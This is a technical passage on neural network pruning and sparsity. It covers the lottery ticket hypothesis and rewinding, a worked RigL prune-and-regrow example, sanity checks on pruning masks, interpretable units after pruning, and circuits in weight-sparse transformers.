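Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network from random weights $\theta_0$, removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer, and reset the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$. They then trained the smaller network and repeated the procedure. They call the resulting subnetwork $m\odot\theta_0$, where $m$ marks the weights kept, a winning ticket if it matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. They hypothesize that large random networks contain such small subnetworks, which train well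 because their initial weights happen to suit the task.

On images of handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and drew new random weights. The ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The ticket kept the full network's accuracy until only about 3% of the weights were left, while the control started to lose accuracy at 21%. The mask alone therefore didn't explain the ticket's success.

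The result did not carry over to deeper networks with standard training settings. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned an image classifier, ResNet-18, to 16.7% of its weights and reset those weights to their initial values. It reached 87.7% accuracy, the same as with a random mask that kept equally many weights in each layer. Resetting the weights instead to their values after 1.4 passes through the data produced subnetworks that beat the full network. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the team removed 70% of ResNet-50's weights without losing accuracy by resetting the rest to their values 4.4% of the way through training. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) reports that later studies confirmed that subnetworks matching the full network's accuracy are hard to find on more challenging tasks.

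To explain why rewinding helps, Frankle and colleagues trained copies of the same subnetwork on the data in different orders and measured the distance between their final weights. On the digit task, copies of a winning ticket ended 2.8 times closer together than copies of a random subnetwork. They also ended closer to the weights the same connections reached in the full network. On ResNet-18, tickets reset to their initial weights had neither advantage, but rewinding made them more stable. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) describes a related hypothesis, that a ticket already lies in the region of weights from which training leads to the full network's solution.

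Lucky initial weights are therefore only part of the explanation. In deeper networks, the surviving weights also need the training from the first few passes through the data, and the mask comes from a fully trained network. Pruning with rewinding seems largely to preserve a solution that the full network had begun to find.

### One prune-and-regrow step

*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced RigL, which starts with a random sparse network and changes its connections during training. Every 100 steps, RigL removes the smallest weights in each layer and adds the same number of connections where the loss has the largest gradient. The new weights start at zero.

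Consider a layer in which four units send signals to three others. Six of the twelve possible connections exist, and dots mark the missing ones:

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0.8&\cdot&\cdot&0.1\\ \cdot&0.7&-0.05&\cdot\\ 0.4&\cdot&-0.6&\cdot\end{bmatrix}.$$

RigL can calculate a gradient even for a missing connection. If $h_i$ is the activation of sending unit $i$ and $\delta_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of receiving unit $k$, then $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial w_{ki}=\delta_k h_i$. With $h=(2,0,1,3)$ and $\delta=(0.1,-0.5,0.2)$, the gradients are

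$$G=\begin{bmatrix}0.2&0&0.1&0.3\\ -1.0&0&-0.5&-1.5\\ 0.4&0&0.2&0.6\end{bmatrix}.$$

Suppose RigL replaces two connections. It removes the weights 0.1 and -0.05, which are the smallest. Among the empty places, the largest gradients are -1.5 and -1.0, both in the second row, so the new matrix is

$$W'=\begin{bmatrix}0.8&\cdot&\cdot&\cdot\\ 0&0.7&\cdot&0\\ 0.4&\cdot&-0.6&\cdot\end{bmatrix}.$$

The two zeros in the second row are connections that training can now change. If the gradients stay about the same, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises these weights to about 0.1 and 0.15. Because the connections start at zero, adding them doesn't change the network's output. ReDo sets a recycled unit's outgoing weights to zero for the same reason.

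The second sending unit is silent, so every gradient in its column is zero. If it is silent on all inputs, RigL can't usefully choose it for a new connection. RigL keeps the unit's existing weight of 0.7 because that weight is large, even though it carries no signal. A unit with no outgoing connections has a $\delta$ of zero, so it gains no incoming ones. Regrowing connections therefore doesn't necessarily revive dormant units. Evci and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that many units ended up disconnected, with only 100 of the 300 units in the first hidden layer and 69 of the 100 in the second still in use.

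The regrown connections do reflect the data. In the digit network, RigL moved connections away from the uninformative edges of the image and towards the centre. It also improved accuracy on ImageNet, where a full ResNet-50 scored 76.8%:

| How connections change | Accuracy with 80% removed | Accuracy with 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Random regrowth | 72.9% | 69.6% |
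| Regrowth by gradient (RigL) | 74.6% | 72.0% |

Random regrowth accounts for more than half of RigL's gain over fixed connections. Much of the benefit therefore comes from being able to change connections at all. When Evci and colleagues kept the connections RigL had found, reset the weights to their original values and trained without further regrowth, accuracy was 70.8%, almost the same as with random fixed connections. So the connections RigL found were useful mainly in combination with the weights learned alongside them.

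### Was the surviving structure discovered?

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested whether pruned networks need the weights they inherit. They mostly studied methods that remove whole channels, which are units that apply one detector across an entire image. After pruning, they either trained the surviving weights further or trained the same small architecture from new random weights. The network trained from scratch got either as many passes through the data as the original network or roughly as much computation, with a cap on ImageNet.

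For one pruned version of ResNet-34 on ImageNet, further training of the inherited weights gave 72.6% accuracy. Training from scratch gave 72.8% with the same number of passes and 73.0% with the larger budget. The researchers had decided in advance how many channels to keep in each layer, so the network trained from scratch contained no information about which channels had survived, and its accuracy was no lower without it. When they removed individual weights instead, training from scratch mostly matched further training of the inherited weights on small datasets but not on ImageNet.

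Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested whether it matters which individual connections survive pruning. They examined lottery tickets and two methods that prune before training. In one check, they chose the mask of surviving connections using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the network on the real data. In another, they moved the surviving connections to random places within each layer. Neither change reduced accuracy. The random masks serve a similar purpose to the frozen random dictionaries used to test sparse autoencoders.

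They then built "random tickets" without using any data to choose the connections. For ResNets, the share kept in layer $l$ of $L$ is proportional to $(L-l+1)^2+(L-l+1)$, apart from a final layer that always keeps 30%. Over four layers, the formula gives shares in the ratio 20:12:6:2, so early layers keep far more of their connections. The results for ResNet-32 on small colour images were:

| Starting point after pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 98% removed |
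|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket, initial weights | 92.6% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Random ticket, initial weights | 93.0% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| Trained weights | 94.1% | 93.0% | 90.8% |
| Trained weights, shuffled within layers | 92.4% | 91.3% | 88.5% |

The lottery tickets did no better than random ones, so pruning helped mostly by setting how many connections each layer kept. Networks that kept their trained weights did better, but shuffling those weights removed the advantage. Trained weights in their original positions therefore contain information that the mask and initial weights don't.

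Later results depend on the pruning method. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) found that when channels were removed at random, new weights did at least as well as inherited ones. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods, which adjust the weights and the mask together, beat retraining from random weights. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) found tickets that consistently outperformed versions with shuffled masks or new weights, especially when few connections remained. Some searches therefore find connections that matter individually. Results are hard to compare across studies because the field has no agreed experimental setting, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

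### Interpretable units after pruning

All these controls measure accuracy, but two equally accurate networks can have different units. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned ResNet-50 in rounds of 20%, rewinding the remaining weights each time, and examined 2,048 units in its last group of layers.

They used network dissection, which compares the parts of images where a unit responds strongly with the parts people have labelled, for example as "dog". It divides the area of overlap by the total area the two cover, and counts the unit as interpretable if the result exceeds 0.05. This threshold is low. If a unit responds strongly to 100 pixels and the label covers 100, an overlap of 10 pixels is enough, since $10/190\approx0.053$.

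The number of interpretable units barely changed until less than 17% of the weights remained, which was also when accuracy began to fall. Pruning didn't make the network more interpretable either. Individual units did change, however. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. Only about 56% of the originally interpretable units therefore kept their concept.

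A researcher who found a dog detector in the pruned network could not assume that the same unit detected dogs in the original. If the unit did change, pruning may not be the only cause, because rewinding also lets units learn something else. To separate the two effects, researchers could rewind the full network to the same point and retrain it without pruning.

### Transformers with very few weights

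Removing connections during training can make a network much easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. After each training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. It keeps all of them at first, then gradually reduces the number over the first half of training.

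The optimiser still updates the removed weights, so they can return. But because the method zeroes them again after every step, a removed weight has to grow large enough in a single update to survive. RigL gives a new connection 100 steps to grow before it can be removed.

To reduce the number of dead units, the method normally leaves each neuron and attention channel at least four nonzero weights. This rule raises the models' loss, and the OpenAI researchers aren't sure they would use it again. They suspect it keeps some irrelevant neurons alive, which could make a random sample of neurons look less interpretable. Rescue in a dictionary carries a different risk, that revived latents look more meaningful than they are. Many neurons still died, and the researchers hope better ways of reinitialising them will help.

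For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers found a circuit by removing as many units as possible while keeping the loss on the task below a set limit. They removed a unit by fixing its activation at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss on the training data. One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second. Deleting the circuits' units severely damaged the model's performance on the tasks, which is good evidence for the use claim in these models.

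Sparsity doesn't guarantee that each unit has one meaning. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other work. Bricken and colleagues had found a related problem when they trained models with sparse activations, and explained it with an example in which four equally common features each predict a different next word and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. The average loss is $\tfrac34\ln3\approx0.82$ if the neuron detects only one feature and $\ln2\approx0.69$ if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

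#### Do dense models have the same circuits?

The OpenAI researchers consider it plausible that sparse and dense models share some patterns of computation, but call their evidence preliminary. The two kinds of model find largely the same words hard to predict, but this could simply reflect the text. More specific evidence comes from a sparse circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. A long list dilutes the signal, so the model closes a nested list with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability were prone to the same mistake, though possibly for a different reason.

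The most direct evidence comes from training a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one. "Bridges" translate each model's activations into the other's, and training rewards the sparse model for matching the dense one's computation. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit for predicting colons had a weaker effect. These edits show that the translated directions affect the dense model's output, but not that they are the dense model's own units. Each bridge also resembles a sparse autoencoder, so it could introduce its own distortions.

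*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, but that this was not true of dense models. The sparse models' readability therefore depends at least partly on how researchers trained them, and a readable circuit in a sparse model is only a hypothesis about a dense one.

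### Resampling as a lottery

Bricken and colleagues tentatively suggest that resampling works like extra lottery tickets. Suppose each start has an independent 30% chance of leading a latent to a useful direction, and latents that don't find one die. With a single start, 30% of latents succeed. Bricken and colleagues resampled at four points in training, so a latent could have up to five starts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.7^5\approx83\%$.

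More draws could explain why resampling leaves more latents in use, but the comparison with lottery tickets is loose. A winning ticket keeps its original random weights or, in deeper networks, the weights from early in training. Resampling instead copies an input into the latent. This worked better than new random weights, so the number of draws can't be the whole explanation.

A latent survives training by staying active, which it can do whenever it helps reconstruct the activations. Mixtures of the model's features, such as "obligation minus date" from the earlier example, could therefore survive too. Luck would then influence the directions themselves, and combining runs would add mixtures to the list of features. If only the model's own features could survive, luck would affect only which of them each run found, and researchers could combine runs to get a more complete list.

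Researchers could test this by adapting the stability experiment of Frankle and colleagues. They would make several copies of a partly trained dictionary, restart the same dead latents in each copy from different inputs or random vectors, and finish training every copy on the same data in the same order. If the revived latents ended up with the same set of directions in every copy, their starting points would have had little lasting influence, though the directions could still be mixtures that the training objective favours. If the directions differed, the dictionaries might have found different true features or different mixtures. Running the test on synthetic data first would show which is more likely.
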